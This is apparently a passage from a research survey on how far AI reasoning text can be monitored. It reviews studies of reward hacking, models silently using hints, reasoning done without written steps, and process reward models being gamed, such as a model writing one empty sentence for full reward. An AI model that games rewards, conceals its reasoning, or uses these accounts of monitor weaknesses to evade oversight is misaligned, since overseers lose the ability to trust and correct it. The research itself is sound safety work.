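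An early answer isn't proof of cheating either. Wang and colleagues warn that training can encourage long reasoning even on questions the model can answer at once, which would raise TRACE scores without any shortcut. In setting their threshold, they also assume that the model wasn't using shortcuts before training.

Detection is harder while the model is still learning the shortcut. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), Wang, Pham and colleagues found that early in training, TRACE scored at most 0.53 on the disguised mathematics answers and a text reader at most 0.43. Their alternative calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make each response more likely, then sorts the responses into two groups by the direction of that change. A strong language model inspects 16 examples from each group. With this inspection, the method detected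 the shortcut from the earliest versions of the model they tested.

### Are the cues too simple?

Nearly all these cues are artificial, and a model can use them without writing anything down. It can map nationality directly to a decision or copy a leaked answer. *Do models say what they learn?* acknowledges that more complex exploits may need written steps, and cites evidence that advanced models often describe such exploits in their reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' training runs, a text reader likewise caught the model more easily when the hint required calculation.

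The experiments therefore provide little evidence about long, elaborate schemes. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* has the same limit, because its three environments were deliberately chosen so that models could exploit the reward without written reasoning. In these environments, prompts automatically optimised to earn reward usually described the exploit. Models trained by reinforcement learning to a similar rate of exploitation mentioned it less consistently.

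Simple shortcuts can also arise without anyone planting them. On multiple-choice questions, a model can earn the reward by guessing. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that final-answer rewards may also encourage models to guess an answer and check it on difficult science problems, because this earns the same reward as deriving the answer. This is a conjecture, and the paper reports no training experiment.

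The study of gradient fingerprints tested a natural loophole of this kind, using logic puzzles from the law school admission test. Its method scored about 0.8, TRACE about 0.6 and the text reader about 0.4. Here, though, GPT-5 supplied the labels by judging whether the reasoning was consistent with the correct solution, so a lucky guess or an honest mistake that led to the right answer could count as reward hacking.

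## Task difficulty and whether the reasoning is needed

A model can base a loan decision on an applicant's nationality, or copy a leaked answer, without writing out any reasoning. Whether it could also do a longer task this way depends on how much it can compute before it has to write.

### Why long calculations pass through the text

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a network with 60 layers performs 60 sequential rounds of computation for each token it writes. Results from later layers can return to earlier ones only through the written tokens.

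Suppose a coin starts heads up and a model has to follow a list of instructions. If it writes as it goes, it can note the side after each one:

| Instruction | flip | leave | flip | flip | leave | flip | flip | leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side showing | tails | tails | heads | tails | tails | heads | tails | tails |

Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next instruction, so the work per token is the same whether there are 8 instructions or 8,000. A 60-layer network that wrote nothing and handled one instruction per layer could follow at most 60 instructions.

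There are quicker silent methods, however. Two neighbouring instructions can be merged into one, since "flip, flip" has the same effect as "leave", and "flip, leave" the same as "flip". If a layer merges every neighbouring pair at once, the eight instructions become four, then two, then a single "flip". That takes three rounds instead of eight, and ten rounds are enough for 1,024 instructions. A network that can count is even faster, because it can just check whether the number of flips is odd. Here there are five flips, so the coin shows tails.

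Counting fails when the order of the instructions matters, for example when each instruction swaps two of five cups and the model has to say where the ball is. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this reliably for lists of every length. Merging pairs would still work for very long lists if the network had learned to do it. In practice, how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning depends heavily on which methods it learned in training, as well as on how many layers it has.

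The summary of a talk by Korbak, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, makes the stronger claim that transformers force models to externalise their reasoning in readable language. The argument supports only the claim that reasoning is externalised, because a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the tokens, but nothing in the architecture guarantees that a person can read them.

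### Rationalisation and computation

In a 2025 study of Gemini models, separate from their work on measuring monitorability, Emmons and colleagues distinguished two uses of reasoning text. A model may write to justify an answer it could have given anyway, which is rationalisation, or because the task is too hard to solve otherwise, which is computation. A hint that only needs copying invites rationalisation, but one that takes several steps to decode should require computation, so the model's use of the hint should be visible in its reasoning.

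The results broadly fitted this. Models often used simple hints without saying so. Complex hints barely increased how often models chose the hinted option compared with no hint, and when models did use a complex hint, they worked it out openly.

Dhoot and colleagues repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families. One of their complex hints numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the correct answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4, where X is 23 and D is 3. The sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hinted answer is C. The researchers measured how much more often a model silently followed a hint than it picked the same option without one. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 points for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, the largest difference was 5 points, for Qwen3-32B.

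They used only questions that the model could already answer correctly in at least two of four attempts. Without that filter, Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to follow complex hints about twice as often. Some of those answers were probably guesses that happened to match the hint on questions the model couldn't solve.

Dhoot and colleagues point out that a low rate of following hints is ambiguous. A model may ignore a complex hint because it can't decode it, or because it is less inclined to cheat when cheating takes effort. In either case, we don't learn what the text would look like if the model did rely on such a hint.

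### Clues that take work to use

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, avoided this issue by instructing models to use the clues it gave them. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) started with 199 hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers. For each model, the researchers dropped any problem it solved in any of ten attempts without a clue. If the model then solved a remaining problem when given a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

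The 131 clues vary in complexity. In one, two colleagues email about a brainteaser in which a donkey bites three inches off a piece of pasta and leaves eight. One of them says that adding 4 to the solution gives the target answer. The pasta was 11 inches long, so the clue points to 15.

To test whether a model needed written reasoning for a clue, METR made it answer immediately and recorded how often it got the clue's answer right. METR classed the clue as trivial if the model was right at least 99% of the time, and as requiring reasoning if it was right at most 1% of the time. The clues based on a professor's opinion, metadata and leaked grading code, which much of the research on hints relies on, were trivial for all three models tested (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B).

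METR then judged the reasoning by two standards. The strict standard requires the model to acknowledge that it used a clue. The relaxed standard also accepts reasoning that shows every major step needed to work out the clue, even if the model misdescribes where the steps came from. For example, if the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", the model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, get 16, later add 7 and answer 23. This reasoning fails the strict standard but passes the relaxed one. If the model credits divine inspiration for 23 and shows no steps, it fails both.

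Models were unreliable by the strict standard, even on complex clues, but almost never failed by the relaxed one. Among 21,272 responses to clues that required reasoning, METR found three that plausibly left out both the reasoning steps and any mention of the clue, and in those three the model may have solved the problem without using the clue.

The relaxed result follows partly from the design, because a model that can't decode a clue silently has to write something about it. The experiment also showed that what the model wrote was readable, in ordinary steps that another model could follow.

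METR also tested whether a monitor could detect the use of a clue without seeing the clue. OpenAI's o3, given each problem and response, caught 99.3% of the responses that used a clue, and about 99% even when the clue was trivial. It correctly cleared 96.2% of the responses that didn't use one. These figures are probably too favourable. The responses without clues came from easier problems, so the monitor may have detected difficulty rather than clue use, and the instruction to use clues made some of the reasoning look odd. Without that instruction, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time.

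METR expects simple behaviour, such as letting a protected characteristic influence the review of a job application, to go undetected in the reasoning more often than behaviour that needs planning. The loan experiment described earlier involves this kind of simple behaviour.

### Hard questions and hard cues

Anthropic's 2025 hint study seems to contradict all this. It found that models disclosed hints less often, on average, when the question was more difficult. But the difficulty of the question and the difficulty of using the cue are separate things, and they pull in opposite directions:

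| | Cue is easy to use | Cue takes work to use |
|---|---|---|
| **Question is easy for the model** | Little need for the cue or the text | Little reason to work the cue out |
| **Question is hard for the model** | The cue is the easiest route and needs no text | The cue is worth using, but only through the text |

Anthropic compared easier and harder questions in the left-hand column, where a harder question gives the model more reason to take a shortcut without mentioning it. Dhoot and colleagues used questions from the top row, which the models could usually answer, and METR used the harder questions in the bottom row. The earlier example of two routes to a reward also depends on how well the model does without written reasoning.

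Part of Anthropic's pattern could also come from how it was measured, because answers to hard questions are less stable. METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 the GPQA science questions twice, without hints either time. Of the 52 questions it got wrong at first, it got 16 right on the second attempt. When the model corrects itself like this on a question that happens to include a correct hint, the usual adjustment for chance often misses it, as explained earlier.

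The distinction may also explain the results of a training experiment in the same study. Anthropic's researchers suspected that models rarely mentioned hints because they made little use of their reasoning, and that rewarding correct answers to harder problems would change this. They trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming problems. At first the model mentioned hints more often, with relative increases of 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, but the rate then levelled off and never exceeded 28% on MMLU or 20% on GPQA.

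The training may have made written reasoning more useful for mathematics and code, but it did not make a professor's opinion harder to copy. Anthropic acknowledges that its test questions did not require the reasoning, and that models may be unable to avoid revealing their real reasoning on harder tasks. Its researchers also rewarded Claude for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to, and these hints were likewise easy to use without mentioning them. The model learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of responses.

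### The same task can need text in one model and not in another

A task doesn't require written reasoning in itself, only for a particular model. Dhoot and colleagues measured this with five families of encoded hints, each at three levels of difficulty:

necessity = accuracy at decoding the hint with reasoning − accuracy when answering immediately

One family of tasks repeats a calculation. In one example, the starting number is 3, and each of three steps multiplies the current number by 83, adds 15 and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The results are 70, 5 and 42. Dividing 42 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which again means option C.

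Nearly every model decoded nearly every hint when it could reason in writing, so the models differed in how much they could do without writing. Almost all of them could solve short elimination puzzles immediately, but OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b needed to write out their reasoning. Most models, though not Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, also needed to write to decode a hint based on multiplying large numbers.

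The multiplication task is easier than it looks, which makes the result less impressive. The hints ask only for the remainder after dividing the product by 4, and that depends only on the last two digits of each number. For 381 × 350, the two remainders are 1 and 2, and their product is 2, so there is no need to calculate the full product of 133,350. A model that uses this shortcut does the same amount of work for five-digit numbers as for three-digit ones, which may be why silent accuracy hardly changed between difficulty levels.

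Some of the measured need for reasoning reflects trouble with the format. When told to answer immediately, OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b often gave no usable answer, and counting those attempts as failures made their need for reasoning look even greater.

Dhoot and colleagues found little or no relationship between how often models concealed hints and whether they could decode them silently. No pairing of model and task had a concealment rate above 30%, even where the model could decode the hint without writing out its reasoning. This suggests that necessity isn't the only reason models reason openly, which fits the propensity that Korbak and colleagues described. That propensity protects observers, but Dhoot and colleagues warn that it could disappear if developers trained models against monitors.

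### Reasoning length, model size and reinforcement learning

Larger models generally do more computation for each token, so they may need to write out less of their reasoning. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI tested this, along with the effects of longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning, in a study summarised in the company's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). They used 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some resemble hint tests. In others, the problems have only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance, and a monitor has to identify which steps the model took. In a third group, the monitor has to predict something about the outcome, such as whether the model cheated.

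In almost every setting, a monitor did substantially better when it read the reasoning than when it read only the actions and final outputs. A test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was an exception, with very low monitorability. Agreeing with a user takes little reasoning, so this exception fits METR's expectation about simple behaviour.

Guan and colleagues compared models at different levels of reasoning effort and found that they were generally more monitorable when they reasoned for longer. Anthropic had compared individual responses and found that reasoning which concealed a hint was, on average, substantially longer than reasoning which mentioned it. These findings are compatible. Longer reasoning gives a monitor more to read, but a model can use many words to argue for a hinted answer, so a long response is not necessarily trustworthy. Training a model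 to write more may not help either. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, allowing longer responses during mathematics training lowered monitorability.

Guan and colleagues improved monitorability by asking the model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had used a hint in a meaningful way, and giving the monitor the new reasoning. This helped especially when the model had reasoned little at first. It helped less when the monitor saw only the replies, which suggests that the models were less forthcoming in their replies than in their reasoning.

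To study the effect of model size, the researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, with the larger models both deeper and wider. They then gave all of them reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. A small model reasoning at length could roughly match a large model reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. Choosing the small model requires extra computation and slightly lowers capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The exact size of this tax is uncertain because the researchers trained each model only once and the medium-sized one was noticeably off the trend.

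Monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little, much as it did in the small models that Xiong and colleagues trained. OpenAI cautioned that two runs could not rule out a decline with much more training. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* and added a filtering method for hint-type tests, because some test items had produced mostly noise.

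### Better prediction and silent reasoning

No-CoT capability is how well a model solves tasks when it must answer without writing its reasoning. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connected it to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A base model is the product of that stage, before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The usual measure of how well it predicts is perplexity:

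perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*(token))

Here *p*(token) is the probability the model gave each token that actually came next. If four successive tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the average is 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.8. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. If it had given all four tokens a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2.

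OpenAI found that models with lower base-model perplexity tend to reason better without written steps, and that some architecture changes also improve this ability. A likely reason is that ordinary text often gives results without showing the steps. A model can predict the digits after "381 × 350 =" well only if it first does the multiplication or recalls the result. Pretraining therefore directly rewards calculating without written steps, regardless of how later training affects the written reasoning.

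OpenAI reported in March 2026 that models were poor at deliberately controlling their own reasoning text, but its November report found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can improve this ability. The November report treats the ability as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

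Later that month OpenAI also published perplexity figures for its own base models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the figures were measured on code that the developers had kept out of the training data. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that they barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. OpenAI's gains in the earlier period came mostly from training after pre-training, including the move to reasoning models.

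If perplexity drives no-CoT capability, this timing would help explain why the December 2025 results were more reassuring than later ones. The curve is uncertain, however, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have adjusted the figures for this. The held-out sample was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact.

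In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiles evidence that base-model perplexity correlates strongly with the no-CoT capability of the finished models. The post concludes that lower perplexity consistently raises this capability and so makes models harder to monitor. Correlation across released models can't establish this alone, because newer models tend to have not only lower perplexity but also more reinforcement learning, different data and sometimes a different architecture. The post recommends that all leading developers publish perplexity alongside no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. A no-CoT time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time without writing its reasoning.

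### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

This concern arose in practice with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's system card confirmed that, on the company's standard tests, the model's reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Monitors that also read the model's actions remained much more reliable.

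The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was far better than earlier GPT models at solving mathematics problems without written reasoning. The institute had little time for testing and warned that the score might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

OpenAI also reported that Astra could not hide reasoning that a task required, as the serial-computation argument predicts. This protects an observer only if the step that would reveal a harmful purpose itself requires written reasoning. A harmful task may require a lot of writing, but most of it could be ordinary planning or arithmetic, and the revealing step could be short enough for the model to take without writing it down.

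OpenAI attributed the decline to the model's greater intelligence and denied that architectural changes or direct training pressure on the reasoning had caused it. Critics replied that the existing trend in capability could not explain such a large drop. They proposed other contributing factors, including pretraining data that now describes how companies monitor their models.

The suspected architectural cause of Astra's decline is recurrent depth, in which the network runs some of its layers more than once for each token. If a model has 60 layers and runs 20 of them twice, it gets 80 rounds of computation per token. Limited computation per token pushes models to write out long calculations, and recurrent depth loosens that limit. draganover cites reports that Astra uses such a design. According to OpenAI, Astra uses only a small amount of it and the effect on monitorability has been minimal.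 OpenAI's November finding that some architectural changes raise no-CoT capability makes the suspicion reasonable, but doesn't establish how much of Astra's decline such changes explain. To measure that, researchers would need versions of the model that differ only in whether layers repeat.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for concern beyond Astra. It draws on the AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of leading models and finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. If general capability is the main cause, these properties will keep weakening as models improve. Developers could reverse whatever part of the weakening comes from repeated layers or the choice of training data, though performance might suffer.

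## Step-level process rewards

Outcome-only training doesn't penalize bad reasoning that ends in the right answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu et al., 2025) gives the example of a puzzle about four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one of which is counterfeit. The model has to find the fewest weighings needed to identify the counterfeit. It starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins, which wouldn't balance even if all four were genuine, and then draws conclusions from which side is heavier. It still gives the correct answer, two. Claude checked a sample of 2,000 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and judged the reasoning flawed in 26% of those with correct answers.

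Process rewards, usually from a process reward model (PRM), are based on the reasoning steps themselves. They could discourage reasoning that doesn't support the answer, or they could teach the model being trained to write steps that merely look right.

### Building a process reward model

Developers split solutions into steps, usually at line breaks, and then label each step. In an early DeepMind study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution. A major mistake is a step that contains an incorrect statement or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the first major mistake count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect.

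Human labels are expensive, so many developers use model-written continuations to label steps instead. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) had a model finish each partial solution eight times and checked the answers. A step's hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. Its soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer.

Labelling steps by sampling continuations also takes a lot of computing. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports using about 23,000 GPU-hours to label nearly a million steps with eight continuations each. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the work by testing the middle of a solution first. If a continuation from there succeeds, the search for the first error moves to the second half. If none does, it moves to the first half. A 16-step solution then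 needs about four rounds of continuations instead of sixteen.

The PRM is usually a language model adapted to output a score *r* between 0 and 1 for each step. If the step's label is *y*, training raises

*y* ln *r* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *r*)

For a step labelled correct, the log-likelihood of the label is −0.11 when the process reward model (PRM) outputs 0.9 and −1.61 when it outputs 0.2. Training increases this value, which pushes the score towards the label.

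To compare whole solutions, developers combine the step scores into one number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the scores, while Wang and colleagues take the lowest. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.41 by the first method and 0.5 by the second. Both methods can favour very short solutions. With multiplication, for example, a solution with twenty steps scored at 0.95 each gets 0.36, while a solution with one such step gets 0.95.

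A PRM can pick the best of many finished solutions, which leaves the model that wrote them unchanged, or it can supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues did both. Reinforcement learning with step rewards raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when the reward model scored only whole solutions.

### One solution, two sets of labels

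A solution printed by Uesato and colleagues shows how human labels and continuation labels can disagree. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The human labels below follow the first-mistake rule. The continuation counts are invented results for a capable model that finishes the solution eight times from each step.

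| Step | Human label | Continuations that reach 12 | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks every day | Correct | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| There are "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | Incorrect | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Final answer: 12 | Incorrect | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |

A person rejects the second step because its claim about days is nonsense. But the step already contains the number 12, so nearly every continuation from it reaches the correct answer.

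A correct step can also be labeled wrong if the model that writes the continuations is weak. If the model finishes a correct partial solution only 10% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 43% of cases, and the correct step gets a hard label of 0. *Beyond the First Error* adds that models which check their own work cause more wrong steps to be labeled correct, because they can recover from a wrong step and still reach the right answer.

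Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained PRMs on different kinds of labels. They tested how well each PRM found the first error in a solution, and how often it picked a solution with the right answer from eight candidates. The error-finding score, out of 100, combines accuracy on faulty and correct solutions.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding errors | Picking from eight |
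|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best for finding errors despite the smaller dataset, while continuation labels were slightly better for picking answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that continuations estimate how likely a solution is to reach the right answer, which is different from whether the current step is correct. The differences in the last column are small, and a majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than all three PRMs.

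Neither kind of label measures whether the model used the step. Human annotators can approve a true statement that had no effect on the answer. Labels based on continuations come closer because they depend on what follows the step, but they don't measure what would have followed without it. If a model could solve the problem from the question alone, almost any harmless step would get a high label.

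### Uesato, Lightman and the case for oversight

Uesato and colleagues tested whether rewarding final answers and supervising reasoning steps lead to different kinds of mistake. They measured two error rates for a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contains at least one mistake, according to human raters.

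The researchers trained one version of the model by repeatedly sampling solutions and imitating those with correct answers. They trained another to imitate human-written solutions, which they counted as process supervision. They then added either process reward models (PRMs), trained on step labels, or outcome reward models (ORMs), trained on whether the final answer was right. In every case the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a vote or a reward model chose among them.

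| Training | Choice among solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Correct answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then ORM rewards | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then PRM rewards | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The two kinds of supervision gave similar final-answer accuracy, but supervising only the final answer left many more errors in the reasoning. The trace figures are rough because they come from 200 problems per model and depend on how rater disagreements are counted. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

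The last two rows show no advantage for step labels over outcome labels in the reward model. This surprised Uesato and colleagues, who found that the scores of the reward model trained on outcome labels (the ORM) agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels themselves only 77%. They suspect that recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer, so the ORM learned to check the steps. They warn that this may not hold in domains other than mathematics, where bad steps more often lead to highly rated outcomes.

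In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise. Most of the solutions were chosen because they had wrong answers but high scores from the current process reward model. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen solutions.

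The resulting PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. The ORM had different training data, but step labels also produced a better model in a smaller experiment where both models were trained on the same solutions.

Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision also helps people oversee models, because it rewards a chain of thought that people have endorsed. They expected it to produce more interpretable reasoning and considered it inherently safer than outcome supervision, under which a model might learn to exploit the reward. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* suggested that the method might improve both performance and alignment compared with outcome supervision if the results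 held beyond mathematics.

The experiments did not test that argument. Lightman and colleagues never used their PRM to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they could not observe how its reasoning would change. Both studies collected labels for whether steps were correct, but neither measured whether the answer depended on those steps. Uesato and colleagues say that the written steps need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations.

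### The argument that step rewards select for plausible text

Critics of process rewards can argue as follows:

1. The scorer's only input is text.
2. Text can score well without playing any part in producing the answer.
3. Training against the scorer will find such text.

If all three hold, step rewards could make reasoning more convincing without making it more faithful.

The PRMs described so far all read only the question and the steps, which fits the claim about input. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that such a scorer can't distinguish genuine reasoning from a justification written afterwards. It also describes an exception, in which researchers give the reward model information about which internal states influenced the output. A scorer limited to text can still check arithmetic and logic, but it can't check whether the model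 used the steps to reach its answer.

There is good evidence that a model can write sound reasoning without using it to choose an answer. In the experiment where the correct option was always A during training, a small model often worked out the right answer and then chose a different one. A PRM could have scored its steps highly even though they did not determine its choice. A scorer could also approve every line of an explanation that the model wrote after giving its answer.

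PRMs can also give high scores to unsound text. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, from Skywork and Qwen, in *Reward Under Attack*. Rewording a solution without changing its meaning lowered the scores by 0.04 or less on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that broke the logic lowered them by 0.07 to 0.85, depending on the PRM and the kind of change. The PRMs therefore missed many errors, but they were not simply rewarding a writing style, at least on ordinary solutions.

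### Training on step scores alone

To see what happens under training pressure, Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on questions from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The reward came only from a process reward model (PRM).

With a small Skywork process reward model (PRM), the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The Qwen PRM checks for the first wrong step, so it found no error in a sentence that contained no mathematics.

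The Skywork-trained model wrote elaborate solutions, so Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of its gain came from style. They reworded its solutions to problems from the 2025 competition, keeping the mathematics the same, and scored them again:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The same kind of rewording had barely affected ordinary solutions, though that test used the larger Skywork PRM. Training probably led the model to use wording that this scorer rates highly but that is rare in ordinary solutions. The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but this doesn't mean the model got better at mathematics, since it still solved almost none of the training problems.

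The experiment strongly supports the claim that optimisation can produce text that only looks right. It is weaker evidence about normal training, because the model could hardly solve any of these problems to begin with and earned nothing for a correct answer. Writing better mathematics may not have been a realistic way for it to raise its score. The study shows that the reasoning was incorrect, but it didn't test whether the answers depended on that reasoning.

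A model that can already solve more of its training problems may be less vulnerable when rewarded only for its step scores. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained two models on the MATH competition problems, using the product of a process reward model's step scores as the only reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 31% on grade-school problems, compared with 71% after outcome-only training. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 92% with either reward. Grade-school problems are easy for the larger model, but its results with the two rewards were also close on harder tests.

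Poor reasoning can have causes other than a faulty learned scorer. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) rewarded a model with half a billion parameters for steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution, and penalised it for writing far more steps than the reference.

| Reward | Accuracy | Logically valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
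| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |

Rewarding only steps gave the highest accuracy but the least valid reasoning. The model wrote long solutions that repeated steps and contradicted themselves, perhaps because each matching calculation earned credit even when the solution as a whole was incoherent. According to the abstract, step rewards improved validity, but the results table shows the opposite. The validity figures come from only 45 questions, so the improvement in validity from adding a small outcome reward needs testing on more questions.

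### Scorers that are harder to fool

One response is to train the scorer on errors whose location is certain. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, create such errors with a symbolic prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from given facts:

1. Generate a chain of reasoning that the prover confirms.
2. Change one step so that it no longer follows from the earlier ones.
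3. Work out all the later steps again as if the changed step were true.
4. Translate both versions into ordinary language, with the same names and background.

The faulty version stays coherent after its mistake, so the PRM can't use later confusion to detect the mistake. The two versions are also written very similarly, so style is little help in telling them apart.

On seven logic tests, a PRM trained this way raised the average score for choosing among eight solutions from 0.528 to 0.591 with Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.567 to 0.615 with Qwen-2.5-7B. The method carried over only weakly to mathematics, where the Llama model's error-finding score rose from 4.1 to 19.2, far below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels.

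Chi and Wang did not train a model against their PRM, so its resistance to optimisation is unknown. The PRM also addresses only incorrect text. The "counterfactual" in the title refers to what would follow from a false step, not to what the model would have answered without that step.

A better scorer can also be trained without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* trains a model to check a solution in writing, label each step, and decide whether the whole solution is correct, but rewards only the final decision. After training on 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model's error-finding score rose from 60.3 to 85.2, higher than every trained PRM in the comparison. This extends what Uesato and colleagues had noticed in their ORM. Written checking seems to be essential, since one model gained 13.9 points when it wrote out its checks but only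 0.7 when it output labels alone.

Learning from outcomes has limits, though. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at judging whole solutions, but its ability to find errors peaked early and then declined, probably because it had learned a shortcut for predicting the verdict. Gains were also smaller on records of AI agents using tools, at 2.5 to 5.4 points, because an agent can fail without taking any clearly wrong step.

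*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that step labels mattered more for a different kind of scorer. When trained on outcome labels alone, that scorer picked solutions about as well as when trained on both outcome and step labels, but its error-finding score was 9.6 points lower.

### Limiting when the scorer counts

Developers can also train against an imperfect PRM less often. In VeriGate, a program checks the final answers, and the PRM supplies rewards only when every sampled answer to a question is wrong. Under ordinary GRPO, the model learns nothing from such a group because all the rewards are equal. These groups are common on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail 66% of the time.

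When Agrawal and colleagues applied the restriction to the reward that had cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's grade-school accuracy to 31%, accuracy returned to 71%, the same as with ordinary training. Their full method, which gives each step credit for its own score and those of later steps, reached 72.1% with the restriction and 67.7% without it.

They also used a second PRM to check whether the model had merely learned to score well on the first. On a set of hard problems, the model trained without the restriction on multiplied scores got 0.51 from the PRM used in training but only 0.03 from the second. The VeriGate model got 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Its higher score from a PRM it had not trained against is some evidence of better reasoning, but both models answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly.

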